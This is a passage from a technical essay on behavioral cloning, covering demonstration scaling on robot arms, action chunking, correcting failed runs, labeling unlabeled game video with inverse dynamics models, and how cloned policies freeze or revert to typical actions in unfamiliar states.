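| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion Policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it generally reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it nearly always reached the ball and delivered it. Its first grasp was on target in 4 of 60 runs with 12 demonstrations and in 53 of 60 with 100. Across all set sizes, 127 of ACT's 150 successes came from a first grasp that was on target. More data therefore helped mainly by preventing the first mistake, and much less by teaching the arm to recover.

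At least two differences may explain why more recordings helped the arm but not the kart. ACT is a neural network with far more capacity than the kart's linear model, which may have had little left to learn from further laps. Each new arm demonstration also put the balls in a new place, whereas another careful lap adds little variety. Cowling cites earlier work in which a policy's ability to generalize depended more on the variety of objects and places in the demonstrations than on the number of demonstrations recorded with each.

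The ten test arrangements lay within the area the demonstrations covered, so the curve for ACT doesn't show what the arm would do with a ball outside that area. The study also doesn't show where more data stops helping, because each kind of policy had the same number of training steps whatever the size of the set. ACT was trained on each frame about 130 times with 12 demonstrations but only 8 times with 200, so the flat parts of the table may reflect too little training. Small differences mean little anyway, because two tests of the same model on the ten arrangements differed by two successes on average.

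Cowling trained two Diffusion Policy models on the same 100 demonstrations, changing only the random seed. Both usually missed with their first grasp, but one went on to reach the ball in 7 of 10 runs and the other in 2 of 20. The demonstrations evidently didn't determine what a policy would do after a miss, so its behavior depended on chance in training.

Collecting more demonstrations is the simplest remedy when an expert has the time, and it keeps the method purely imitative. Pretraining can replace some of these demonstrations, as π0.5 shows with 12 and 25 demonstrations, though a pretrained policy also reflects the habits of the people who operated other robots.

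### Acting in chunks

A policy can also limit the damage from its errors by carrying out a chunk of actions between observations. In Cowling's study, ACT carried out 100 actions, or 3.3 seconds' worth, before observing again.

Executing several actions between observations can reduce drift. Suppose a robot's drift off course shrinks by 10 percent per step if nothing reacts to it, and a cloned policy's mistaken reaction adds back 20 percent of the drift it last observed. A policy that observes at every step multiplies the drift by 1.1 per step, or by 2.6 over ten steps. If it observes once in ten steps and the mistake affects only the first action, the drift falls to 43 percent of its initial size. If the mistake affects all ten actions, each adding 20 percent of the initial drift, the drift grows by a factor of 1.65, which is still less than 2.6.

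Zhang and colleagues prove that when the system is stable both on its own and under the expert, sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent errors from growing exponentially, without adding noise to the demonstrations. The earlier proof that errors must grow in such systems does not apply, because it covers smooth policies that respond only to the current state, and a policy partway through a chunk is responding to an earlier one.

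Many robot arms come close to meeting the stability condition. Their policies output a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there, so a slightly wrong target leaves the arm slightly out of place. A robot balancing on one leg does not meet the condition, and it could fall during a long chunk of actions. Such a system needs different demonstrations, for example ones with added noise.

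In August 2026, Zeng and colleagues asked whether chunks help in practice because they slow the growth of errors. They trained policies to predict 15 actions from two frames, then varied how many of those actions the robot carried out before looking again. On four simulated tasks, policies cloned from people did best with an intermediate number. Policies cloned from a scripted expert that used only information the policy also had did best carrying out one action at a time. When they gave the furniture-assembly script human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up a part, longer stretches became best again.

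They then tried to reduce compounding errors directly on the furniture task. If chunks helped mainly by limiting those errors, extra data or corrections should have made chunks less necessary. With only 100 demonstrations, even the clone of the memory-free script did best with chunks of four actions, which fits Zhang and colleagues' account. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, more data changed the best chunk length only slightly. Three rounds of corrections also changed it slightly for the clone of the memory-free script, and not noticeably for the clone of the script with human-like habits.

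Giving the policy more memory had a larger effect. On the simulated tasks, policies that saw enough past frames did best, or nearly so, when they took a new observation after every one or two actions. With 1,000 demonstrations from the script with human-like habits, the best long-memory policy succeeded in 93.2 percent of runs and the best two-frame policy in 90.6 percent. Zeng and colleagues also tested two real tasks, tipping a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a tight bag. The best two-frame policies carried out eight actions between observations and succeeded in 75 percent of the pill trials and 80 percent of the paper trials. Eight-frame policies did best with two actions between observations, succeeding in 90 and 85 percent. Each of these rates comes from 20 trials, so the real tests support the pattern but would not establish it alone.

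Zeng and colleagues disagree with Zhang and colleagues partly because they studied different circumstances. Zhang and colleagues show that chunks can stop errors from growing, while Zeng and colleagues show that this was not the main benefit on their tasks once they had moderate amounts of data. Still in dispute is Zhang and colleagues' finding that chunks helped even with a scripted expert that needed no memory. Zeng and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training set was small or because the script succeeded only about 70 percent of the time. Keeping only its successes might have made its behavior look as though it depended on memory.

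A person's pauses can badly affect a policy without memory, as they did with Cowling's arm. The operator sat still for a median of 2.8 seconds at the start of each recording, and Diffusion Policy models trained on these recordings failed to start moving in 106 of 110 runs. After Cowling trimmed the pauses, the models failed to start in 15 of 150 runs. The table above gives the results for the trimmed version. SmolVLA, trained on the untrimmed recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 runs.

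Chunk length explains part of this. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predicted about 1.6 seconds ahead, so from the opening frames they typically predicted keeping still throughout. ACT predicted 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually included the start of the movement, and it always started moving. But π0.5 also predicted only 1.7 seconds ahead and never froze, and Cowling has no explanation for this.

A policy can match a person at every step and still produce a run that no person would. For example, a robot arm that freezes for 30 seconds does in every frame what the operator did in a frame that looked the same, but no operator would stay still for that long.

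Chunking doesn't change the training goal, which is still to predict what the person did next, but it makes the policy less responsive than the person. If somebody moved the ball just after ACT's last observation, the arm would keep moving towards the old position for up to 3.3 seconds.

### Learning from failed runs

A policy that practices visits the states its own mistakes lead to, which is what makes DAgger effective, but nobody is there to say what to do in them. *Learning from Failure* fills the gap with a method called Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC). Its developers pretrain three models on about a million samples of video of people handling objects. A policy proposes chunks of 30 actions, a dynamics model predicts the scene after a chunk, and a value model estimates how close a scene is to success. They adapt the last two using about 400 runs that the robot collected in three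 hours without a person steering it. For each task, they then proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the policy on 25 demonstrations, which a person gives by remote control.
2. Run the policy 20 times. A person resets the scene each time and records success or failure.
3. For each state in a failed run, find a state from a successful run that looks similar and has about the same predicted progress. If nothing is close enough, skip the state.
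4. Generate several candidate chunks by blending what the policy would do in the failed state with what it would do in the successful one.
5. Predict the result of each candidate and keep the one with the highest value.
6. Retrain the policy on the successful runs and the corrected ones, then repeat from step 2 once.

The value model learns from the outcome of each run. A scene t steps before the end of a run has a value of γᵗ if the run succeeded and −γᵗ if it failed, where γ is slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a scene ten steps before success would have a value of 0.90, and one a hundred steps before it 0.37. The highest-value candidate is the one the models predict will bring the robot closest to success, even if a person would have chosen differently.

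The developers report that average success over seven real tasks rose from 40 to 81 percent. Five tasks used a wheeled robot and two used a fixed arm. With 15 trials per task, the averages correspond to 42 and 85 successes in 105 trials. An increase this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, though the figures for single tasks are much less certain.

The team also tested the corrections directly by returning the robot to 30 failed states, having it carry out one correction, and letting the original policy finish. The robot succeeded in 19 of the 30 runs with the highest-valued correction, 10 with the middle one, and 1 with the lowest-valued one. The ranking evidently helps predict which actions work.

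The comparison behind the 40 percent is less informative, because the starting policy had only the 25 demonstrations. On the five wheeled-robot tasks, success rose from 41.3 to 85.3 percent. Training on the same practice runs without corrections reached 62.7 percent, so the corrections account for about half of the rise. None of the six methods in the main comparison cloned a policy from more demonstrations. Cowling's ACT rose from 28 to 93 percent success when the number of demonstrations increased from 25 to 100. That was a different task and robot, but a few dozen more demonstrations might have closed much of the gap here too.

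Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say on the project's web page, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, that the improvement happens "without human intervention". People gave no corrective actions, but they supplied the 25 demonstrations for each task, reset the scenes and judged every run. Gao and colleagues count resets and supervision among the main burdens of practice on real robots, and DGAC avoids only part of this work.

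The corrections also work best close to success, since the method still relies on examples of success near the failure. Of the 37 failed runs the team examined, all 14 that had gone only slightly wrong supplied training corrections, as did 10 of the 15 with larger deviations. In the other 8, the scene had changed so much that no action could have completed the task. The method should have skipped these runs, but 18 percent of their frames passed every check and entered the training data, where they made up about 7 percent of all corrections.

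DGAC starts from imitation and then trains for success. Its candidates come from a policy trained on human video and demonstrations, which keeps the first corrections fairly close to what people do. The gain came from choosing candidates by predicted success. When the team trained on randomly chosen candidates instead, success was only 52.0 percent, worse than with no corrections. The method of Espinosa-Dice and colleagues still aims at imitation, because it rewards the policy for resembling the expert during practice.

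Practice also changes the mix of training data. Judging from the success rates on the wheeled robot's tasks, two rounds of practice added about 23 of the robot's own successful runs to the 25 human demonstrations. With more rounds, the robot's runs would outnumber the demonstrations, and training would keep any habit that led to success, including habits no person has.

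## What changes when the demonstrations are unlabeled videos

The robot arms and cars described so far learned from recordings that included every movement the person made. Most video doesn't come with a record of these actions, so developers first use an inverse dynamics model, or labeler, to infer them. The labeler makes mistakes, and people who post videos aren't trying to supply demonstrations, so a policy cloned this way can go wrong in more ways than a policy cloned from a logged drive.

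### Video PreTraining

This work follows the pattern of an OpenAI agent that plays Minecraft, a building game in which players gather materials such as wood and stone and craft them into tools. OpenAI points out in its announcement of the agent that language models never faced the problem of missing actions, because in text the action is the next word.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, describe the method, which has five steps:

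1. Hire people to play. OpenAI paid contractors $20 an hour and at first asked them only to play as they normally would. A modified copy of the game logged every frame along with the keys and mouse movements.
2. Train the labeler on 1,962 hours of these recordings. It is a neural network that takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and outputs an action for each frame.
3. Search the web for videos, using phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners". This yielded about 270,000 hours. A small image classifier then removed other game modes and frames with logos or the player's face on them, which left about 70,000 hours.
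4. Label that footage in overlapping windows, keeping only the answers for the middle 64 frames of each. Frames near the edge of a window have too little before or after them.
5. Clone a policy from the labeled footage with the logarithmic loss.

Steps 2 and 5 train networks of about the same size on similar problems, but the labeler estimates p(a_t | o₁, …, o_T) from the whole clip, while the policy estimates π(a_t | o₁, …, o_t) from only the frames up to the present. If the inventory screen opens in frame 50, the labeler can tell that the player pressed E just before. A policy that has seen only the frames up to 49 has to guess that the player is about to want something from the inventory. With the same contractor recordings, labeling needed roughly a hundredth of the data that cloning did.

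The labeler's errors also don't compound, because it never acts in the game and a wrong label doesn't change the next frame. On held-out contractor recordings, it got 90.6 percent of key presses right and explained 97 percent of the variation in mouse movement.

Baker and colleagues ran the cloned policy 2,500 times, for an hour or 72,000 actions each time. It chopped down trees, made planks, swam, hunted animals, and climbed by jumping and placing a block under itself. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, against 5.44 for the contractors. Making a crafting table is an early milestone that takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. Compounding errors would explain the gap, but so would a policy that drifts from one activity to another, as many players do in videos, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

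Fine-tuning on 420 hours of play in which contractors built a simple house raised the number of crafting tables 213-fold, and the policy began to make stone tools. If that increase applies to the rate of 0.19 tables an hour, the policy made about 40 an hour, far more than the contractors made in ordinary play. It would then have been repeating an early step of the task much more often than a person has any reason to.

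Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The agent obtained the diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of ten-minute runs, compared with 12 percent for people given the same goal, and made iron pickaxes in over 80 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for people. A penalty for departing from the cloned policy kept the agent from forgetting its skills. The penalty shrank by a fixed factor each round, falling to about a seventh of its starting weight over roughly 4,000 rounds, so that the agent could eventually pursue the reward even if that took it far from the cloned policy.

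### Later agents that use the recipe

Yue and colleagues tested how much inferred labels add by training one policy on a tenth of their labeled gameplay and another on the same tenth plus unlabeled video with inferred actions. On held-out play, perplexity was 1.40 for the first policy and 1.08 for the second. Perplexity is the exponential of the logarithmic loss, so the typical probability given to the true action was about 71 percent for the first and 93 percent for the second. A policy trained on all the true labels did better than both, which they attribute partly to the quality of the inferred labels.

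Magne and colleagues read most actions directly from the videos instead of inferring them. Some players show a small picture of a game controller in the corner of their videos, with the pressed buttons lit up. The team located the picture in each video by comparing it with about 300 templates, then trained a network to read the buttons and joysticks from it. The network read 96 percent of buttons correctly and was less accurate on joysticks. The team covered the picture when training the policy, because the policy could have learned to copy the actions from it. In a game left out of the training data, fine-tuning this policy worked better than training a new one on the same footage, by 10 percent on average and by up to 52 percent on some tasks when footage was scarce.

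Other teams have tried to build labelers that work in more than one program. *D2E* (2025) trains a single labeler on many games and applies it to games outside its training data. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) fine-tunes a model that already handles images and text to detect clicks, drags, scrolls and typing in screen recordings.

Standard Intelligence's labeler for FDM-1 looks at minutes of history because some key presses have no visible effect until later. Copying text, for example, changes nothing on the screen until the person pastes it. The labeler first fills in the actions it is most confident about, then uses them to infer the harder ones. The policy can take in nearly two hours of video at once, compared with about six seconds for OpenAI's agent.

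| Work | What the agent operates | Source of true actions | Video labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Minecraft | 1,962 hours of contractors' play | 70,000 hours |
| Magne and colleagues | More than 1,000 games | Controller pictures in the videos | 40,000 hours after filtering |
| *D2E* | Desktop games | 259 hours of people's play | About 1,000 hours |
| Standard Intelligence | Desktop software | 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings | 11 million hours |

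### Labels that are wrong in the same way each time

If a labeler picks the wrong key at random in one frame in ten, the right key still gets about nine labels in ten in any given situation, so a policy that always takes the most probable action would be unaffected. If the labeler misreads one kind of situation every time, the wrong key is the most common label there, and training on more footage raises the probability the policy assigns to it.

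In *Pixels to Keys*, Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) found errors of the second sort in labelers for the racing game Trackmania and the shooting game Cyberpunk 2077. In one Trackmania clip, a car had hit a barrier and the player was reversing to the right to get free. The camera movement made this look like driving forward to the left, and the labeler labeled it that way. The Trackmania labeler also missed braking in mid-air, which has no immediate visible effect. The Cyberpunk labeler sometimes labeled walking backwards as walking forwards.

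The barrier clip shows the player recovering from a mistake, which is what a cloned policy most needs to learn. A policy trained on the clip's label would learn to steer into the barrier. This is only one clip, and Pillai and colleagues don't report whether recoveries get worse labels in general. There is reason to expect it, though, because recoveries are unusual and the team suspects that its labeler partly learned what players usually do. The labeler's scores on the steering and forward keys were only slightly better than those of policies that predict the next key without seeing any later frames. When a player in Cyberpunk moved sideways after being shot, the labeler added a forward press that hadn't happened. Such labels make the player's actions look more typical than they were.

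Overall accuracy hides such errors. Trackmania players press the forward key about four times as often as left or right, so a labeler that always predicts "forward" gets a respectable overall score even though it can't detect steering. Pillai and colleagues therefore scored each key separately with F1, which combines the share of predicted presses that were real with the share of real presses that the labeler found, and has a maximum of 1. Their best Trackmania labeler was right 93.8 percent of the time overall, but scored 0.69 on the brake. They also cite *VideoAgentTrek*, whose labeler scores 0.78 over all actions and 0.14 on key presses. Their own labelers learned from an hour of play or less, which must explain some of the errors. They argue that more data can't remove the ambiguity of a flat picture in which the camera moves independently of the player.

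Covariate shift also affects labelers. Pillai and colleagues report that the keyboard accuracy of *D2E*'s labeler fell to 63 percent on one game missing from its training data and 28 percent on another. OpenAI's figure of 90.6 percent comes from contractor recordings, and no one can compute it for the web videos because nobody logged the keys. The contractors played at the game's darkest brightness setting, while many online videos use a brighter one, so Baker and colleagues varied the brightness and colors during training. An earlier method retrained the labeler on the cloned policy's own runs to cover more states. Baker and colleagues decided against this because a policy that explores poorly would limit the labeler, and they expected contractors to reach most of the states that matter.

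The harm from wrong labels depends on the task. Baker and colleagues trained labelers on increasing amounts of Minecraft play by contractors and cloned a new policy from each labeler's labels. The policies learned to craft only when the labeler had trained on at least 10 hours of play, and their crafting stopped improving at around 100 hours, which would have cost about $2,000. But crafting is common in Minecraft videos, and the test doesn't show how the extra hours affected rare actions.

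Standard Intelligence compared policies trained on its inferred labels with policies trained on contractors' true actions. The policies trained on inferred labels did better on mouse-dependent tasks, such as hitting a target, but improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to noise in the labels. The contractor runs ended early because they had used up their smaller dataset, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of the amount of data.

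In robotics, an inferred action is a set of joint positions, and small errors matter more. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) turns videos of people into videos of a robot doing the same task, then infers the robot's actions from them. The inferred wrist positions were less accurate than those from a separate estimate of the person's hand, so the method corrects the wrist afterwards and keeps the inferred finger positions.

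### What the player knew

Even a perfect label records what the player did but not why. Baker and colleagues mention that players stop moving to wait for something in the game, to think, or to fetch a glass of water. In the video, a player who is fetching water looks the same as one who is thinking. The policy can learn only how often people pause in similar scenes, and it then pauses at random.

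In Yue and colleagues' example from the racing game Need for Speed, the player may put the car in gear at any moment during the countdown, so a player who hasn't done so yet becomes more likely to do it as the countdown runs. Their policy doesn't receive its own earlier actions, so it can't determine whether it has already shifted. Players' controller settings are also hidden. Magne and colleagues note that some players remap their buttons or change the joystick's sensitivity, so the same recorded input means different things in different videos.

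This is another case of misspecification, which expert corrections don't remove. Longer memory helps with anything that was once on the screen, but not with things that never appeared there, such as the glass of water. That help is one reason Standard Intelligence put so much work into fitting hours of video into its policy.

Many players also talk while they play. Baker and colleagues had closed captions for about 17,000 hours of their footage, and they fine-tuned a smaller version of the policy to take the captions as an extra input. Given a sentence such as "I'm going to explore", the agent traveled significantly farther from its starting point than with most other sentences. Sentences about seeds made it collect more seeds. The captions provided some information about the players' intentions that the frames lacked, though the team calls the effect weak.

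Magne and colleagues found no benefit from giving their policy more than one frame, and suggest that in action games the current frame usually contains enough information. They chose test tasks in which the opening frame would be enough to prompt the right behavior, so the result is little evidence about tasks where the player has to remember something.

### Policies that repeat their last action

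Giving a policy more history can make it worse. Players hold keys down for many frames at a time. If a player changes keys once a second in a recording with 20 frames a second, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the player in 95 percent of frames, but it would never change its action when run by itself.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe the general problem. Cloning learns which parts of the input go along with the expert's action, whether or not they caused it, and once the policy's own behavior shifts the states it meets, the coincidence may no longer hold. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version with past actions the copycat problem. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of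 a car approaching a pedestrian. The expert brakes on seeing the pedestrian, but the copycat keeps doing what it did a moment ago, and so brakes late or not at all. Its error is low on both the training recordings and held-out ones.

*Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (2020) reports an experiment with 20 video games in which each training frame displayed a code for the player's previous action. Clones trained on these frames performed 47.8 percent worse on average than clones trained without the code. When training also used records of where the players had been looking, the drop was 34.0 percent, perhaps because the gaze data directed the policy towards the parts of the picture that people used.

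Hiding past actions doesn't fully solve the problem, because a policy that sees several frames can infer the previous action by comparing them, much as a labeler does. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that cloned policies commonly do this, and lists six earlier studies in which policies that saw past frames did worse than policies that saw only the current one.

Yue and colleagues ran into the copycat problem with their game-playing policy, which scored well on recordings but played poorly. It played better once they hid the past actions, but this meant giving up cases like the gear-shift example. FDM-1 receives its past actions along with the frames, though Standard Intelligence has masked them in small-scale experiments to slow overfitting.

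Cars that stop and never start again show how copying leads to compounding errors. A 30-second wait at a red light, recorded at 20 frames a second, supplies about 600 frames in which the car is stopped and stays stopped, for every frame in which it pulls away. A policy that relies on its own speed will learn from this to stay stopped. If it then stops by mistake on an empty road, the scene doesn't change and its speed remains zero, so it keeps standing still. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem and reports that, in simulated driving, the share of runs that ended with the car stuck rose with the amount of training data.

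*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still for the last 8 seconds before time ran out. It reports that a stuck car can start moving again when a vehicle in front moves off, because this changes the image. Training one part of the network to predict whether the car should be moving reduced the failures, although some remained at traffic lights.

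Minecraft agents get stuck in the same way. Players did nothing in 35 percent of frames, but early versions of OpenAI's clone did nothing in as many as 95 percent. Baker and colleagues don't analyze the cause, but a player who stands still produces a frame much like the previous one, so the mechanism may be similar. Crafting improved when they removed the idle frames from the training data, though they later found it best to remove only runs of three or more idle frames.

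Some versions of the policy still did nothing fairly often, even though their training data no longer contained any idle frames. These versions chose each key independently. Suppose that players in some situation move forward and attack half of the time, and move left and drop an item the other half. A policy that chooses the four keys independently presses each with probability one half, so all 16 combinations are equally likely. Players used only two of them, so the policy does something no player did seven times out of eight, and it presses nothing one time in 16. OpenAI's final policy chose most keys jointly for this reason. This error comes from how the network represents actions, and it occurs in a situation the demonstrations cover well.

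### What people publish and what developers keep

A company that hires drivers can ask them to record everything, but the people who make web videos choose what to include, and developers then make further choices.

Baker and colleagues searched for tutorials, beginners' guides and "let's play" series, in which a player records a whole game and comments on it. They rejected anything with "timelapse" or "multiplayer" in its description. Tutorials probably contain few mistakes, because their makers want to show the right way to play, while a beginner's first session probably contains many. The search terms included both kinds, and the team reports the hours of footage but not the number of falls, deaths or wrong turns in it.

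Magne and colleagues' collection contains a similar mix of polished play and play with mistakes. On-screen controller displays first became popular among speedrunners, who try to finish a game as fast as possible and tend to publish their best attempts. Casual players have adopted them more recently. The videos last 1 hour and 50 minutes on average, and many show livestream chats, which suggests that much of the collection consists of long sessions with their mistakes left in. Yue and colleagues had a model cut out introductions and other scenes without gameplay. Screen recordings of office work or programming may contain more corrections than any of these, because people constantly mistype and undo.

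Few studies count recoveries directly. In the closest one, Hu and colleagues found few recoveries in recordings of robots. Those recordings were staged demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how often a Minecraft player falls into a hole and climbs out. Someone could estimate that rate from the player's health, which the game always displays.

Developers' filters can remove recoveries too. After a mistake, people often stop to think before they act. A filter that keeps only busy stretches will tend to drop those pauses, so the policy trains on the correction without the hesitation before it. Baker and colleagues also split videos wherever the classifier found too many logos or other overlays, and kept any clip of five seconds or longer. A recovery may therefore end up in a different clip from the mistake.

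It's also unclear which people the clone resembles. As OpenAI's clone trained on web video, its error on held-out web video kept falling, but after seven passes through the data its error on the contractors' play began to rise. Baker and colleagues suggest that the contractors may play differently or that their videos may look different. The difference in look seems the more likely cause, because a little fine-tuning on the contractors' house-building recordings quickly lowered the error on their other play, which looks similar but has different goals.

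### Whether scale makes up for it

Supporters of web video can reply that most of these problems come from small datasets. A hired driver seldom ends up sideways across two lanes, but millions of hours of dashcam footage must include many drivers who did and recovered. A large enough archive therefore already contains the cases that DAgger has to create. Minecraft also generates a new world for each game, so the 70,000 hours of video cover a very wide variety of places, and a clone that couldn't handle unfamiliar terrain would have made little progress.

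OpenAI's results support part of this argument. Clones trained on less than about 5,000 hours made no crafting tables. After fine-tuning on house building, only the clone trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. Clones trained on up to 1,000 hours learned from contractors' recordings and the others from web video, so the source of the data changed along with its amount.

Without fine-tuning, a clone with 71 million weights crafted more than the main one with 500 million, but after fine-tuning the larger one crafted more. Baker and colleagues think the large network may have picked up visual quirks of web video that the fine-tuning then corrected. They also say that a policy's loss on recordings didn't reliably predict how well it played, so showing that scale lowers the loss doesn't show that it reduces compounding errors.

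The evidence on causal confusion conflicts. Yue and colleagues expected in 2025 that larger models and datasets would let them give the policy its past actions again. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, the later paper in the same series, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. This is plausible because a policy that copies its last action is wrong mostly in the frames where the player changes keys, and those frames account for most of its remaining loss. The policy can reduce that loss only by learning what in the picture prompted the change, which a larger network with more examples is more likely to do.

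The driving experiments suggest the opposite. The inertia problem grew with more data, overall results improved little, and in one test, with dense traffic in a new town, the policy trained on 100 hours did worse than the one trained on 50. These results show that adding ordinary driving, in which the car nearly always does what it did a moment before, can strengthen a policy's tendency to repeat what it was just doing. They don't show what would happen at a thousand times the scale, because the networks started from random weights and the amounts of data were tiny next to the 8,300 hours used for the gameplay result.

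More footage is most likely to help when the video shows the reason for a change of action and the labeler labels that change correctly. The example of the pedestrian stepping off the kerb meets both conditions. When a player reverses off a barrier, the labeler may mislabel the change, even if the archive contains many such examples.

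## What cloned policies do in states no human demonstrated

A cloned policy can reach states that the developer's video doesn't cover, however much video there is, and the recordings don't determine what it does there. Suppose the hired driver never drifts more than 30 centimeters from the center of the lane, and turns the steering wheel back one degree for every 10 centimeters of drift. The three policies below steer exactly as the driver did in every recorded frame.

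| Distance from lane center | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1° back | 1° back | 1° back |
| 30 cm | 3° back | 3° back | 3° back |
| 1 m | 10° back | 3° back | straight ahead |

Policy A applies the driver's rule at any distance. Policy B does too, but never turns the wheel further than the driver did. Policy C goes straight ahead outside the recorded range, because the driver's average steering angle was zero. If a gust of wind pushes the car a meter to one side, A brings it back firmly, B brings it back gently, and C drives on with two wheels over the line. The driver might have done something else, such as braking.

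All three policies have zero error on the recordings and would have zero error on held-out footage of the same driver, so that footage can't be used to rank them. Another thousand hours of careful driving wouldn't distinguish them either, but an afternoon of driving in wind might, because gusts could push the car into states missing from the recordings.

Recordings can also leave it unclear what the driver was reacting to. If every car that slowed down in front had working brake lights, a policy that brakes when it sees brake lights does the same thing in every recorded frame as one that brakes when the gap closes. Only the second will brake when a car with broken brake lights slows down.

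The network's design, its starting weights and the order of the examples make some policies that fit the training data much likelier than others. The lifelogging proposal assumes that with enough video the human-like policy becomes the likeliest. Experiments can test this claim about how networks generalize. Cowling's two Diffusion Policy models trained on the same 100 demonstrations but behaved differently after a missed grasp. That is evidence against the claim, but 100 demonstrations is very little data.

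### Freezing

A cloned policy in trouble often stops making progress, like the Mario clones that stayed pressed against obstacles and the cars that stopped and never started moving again. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, using nine simulated tasks in which two robot arms handle objects such as mugs, fruit and glasses. People demonstrated each task 214 to 616 times by remote control, and they often hesitated just before a delicate movement, such as closing the gripper on a glass. The cloned policies tended to stop at the same points, and in failed runs they often stayed there.

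The policies may have copied the operators' pauses, as some policies on Cowling's arm did. Whether a copied pause ends can depend on how the policy picks its actions. Suppose an operator holds still for 20 steps and all the frames look the same. In 19 of the 20 frames, the operator's next action is to keep still. A policy that chooses at random in those proportions moves on after 20 steps on average, but one that always takes the most likely action never does. But the policies that Chen and colleagues mainly tested predicted a full second of movement at a time, which ought to carry them past a pause that short, so copied pauses may not be the whole cause. Scarce data and a choice between several reasonable next moves may also contribute.

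To free stuck arms, the system moves them part of the way towards their starting position when they have barely moved for a while, then lets the policy continue. This raised success by 5 to 10 percentage points over 1,000 simulated trials per task, which suggests that at least 5 to 10% of runs had been failing because the arms were stuck.

The team also tried the push on a real three-fingered hand that had to plug in a connector, raising the arm five centimeters when the hand stalled. Success rose by 15 to 35 points, though with 20 trials, 15 points is only three extra successes. The hand's policy had learned from a million runs by another policy trained in simulation, so it had no hesitant human operator to copy. Chen and colleagues attribute its stalls to the difference between simulation and reality. *STEP* (2026) reports that real robots can also get stuck when successive actions differ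 so little that the motors can't overcome static friction.

In longer simulated tasks, *CoachSI* (2026) found that 97 percent of continuations from stalled runs made no further progress within 320 steps. The policies could do the individual subtasks, since they succeeded on 79 and 86 percent of tasks that needed only one. Replacing the overall instruction with the correct next subtask made the policies complete it 4.6 times as often. *CoachSI* concludes that a stalled policy has the skill it needs and fails to use it. But the increase was 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3 percent to about 13, so most stalled runs stayed stalled even with the correct instruction.

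A person who had made no progress for 320 steps would try something else. Freezing is still usually the mildest way to fail, because a robot that isn't moving doesn't break things. But it can do harm if it stops at the wrong moment, as when an arm freezes halfway through pouring from a kettle and the water keeps flowing.

### Falling back on what is typical

An unfamiliar scene might instead push a policy towards whatever is most typical of its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found this pattern in networks that classify images and text or estimate numbers. They trained on eight datasets and then tested on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as noisy pictures, or sketches of things that had appeared only in photographs during training. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small second model could be trained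 to tell the new inputs from the original ones. As unfamiliarity increased, the main network's answers moved closer to one fixed answer, roughly the one that would have given the lowest training loss if the network had received no input.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" explains why a network's output often moves toward a constant as its inputs become less familiar. Each layer multiplies its input by learned weights and adds a constant. An unfamiliar input matches the weights poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants largely determine the output. Together, these constants produce something close to the best fixed answer, the one that would minimize training loss if the network ignored its input.

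For a policy cloned with the logarithmic loss, the best fixed answer is to give each action a probability equal to its frequency in the recordings, whatever the state. A clone of the Minecraft players that had reverted completely to this answer would stand idle about a third of the time, as the players did, and otherwise mainly press the most common keys. For a steering policy trained on squared error, the best fixed answer is the average angle, which is how policy C behaves. People often take these actions too, but they do so in response to what they see, whereas a policy that goes straight ahead regardless of the road is dangerous on a bend.

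Kang and colleagues also showed that the fallback can be cautious. Their system sorted small photographs into ten categories, gaining 1 point for a right answer, losing 4 for a wrong one and scoring 0 if it declined to answer. A blind guess would lose 3.5 points on average, so a network trained to predict the score of each choice declined more often as the pictures got noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the correct categories almost never declined, because "decline" was never the correct category.

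A cloned policy resembles the ordinary classifier. It would fall back on caution only if the people in the recordings were cautious most of the time, and dashcam footage contains far more ordinary driving than pulling over. It is less certain that cloned policies revert in this way, because Kang and colleagues tested single predictions, not policies that act repeatedly, and they name imitation learning as something still to study. They also found exceptions, such as inputs altered on purpose to fool the network.

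Some robot policies fall back on one recorded demonstration rather than an average of several. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) cloned a policy from 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then put the cup in new places, slid it out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions, including pictures of a cat and a dog. In every case, the policy almost exactly repeated one of its recorded movements. When the cup was between demonstrated positions, the policy replayed one of the neighboring movements, whereas a policy that had learned the general skill would have blended them. With distractions, it usually reverted to the same one or two movements.

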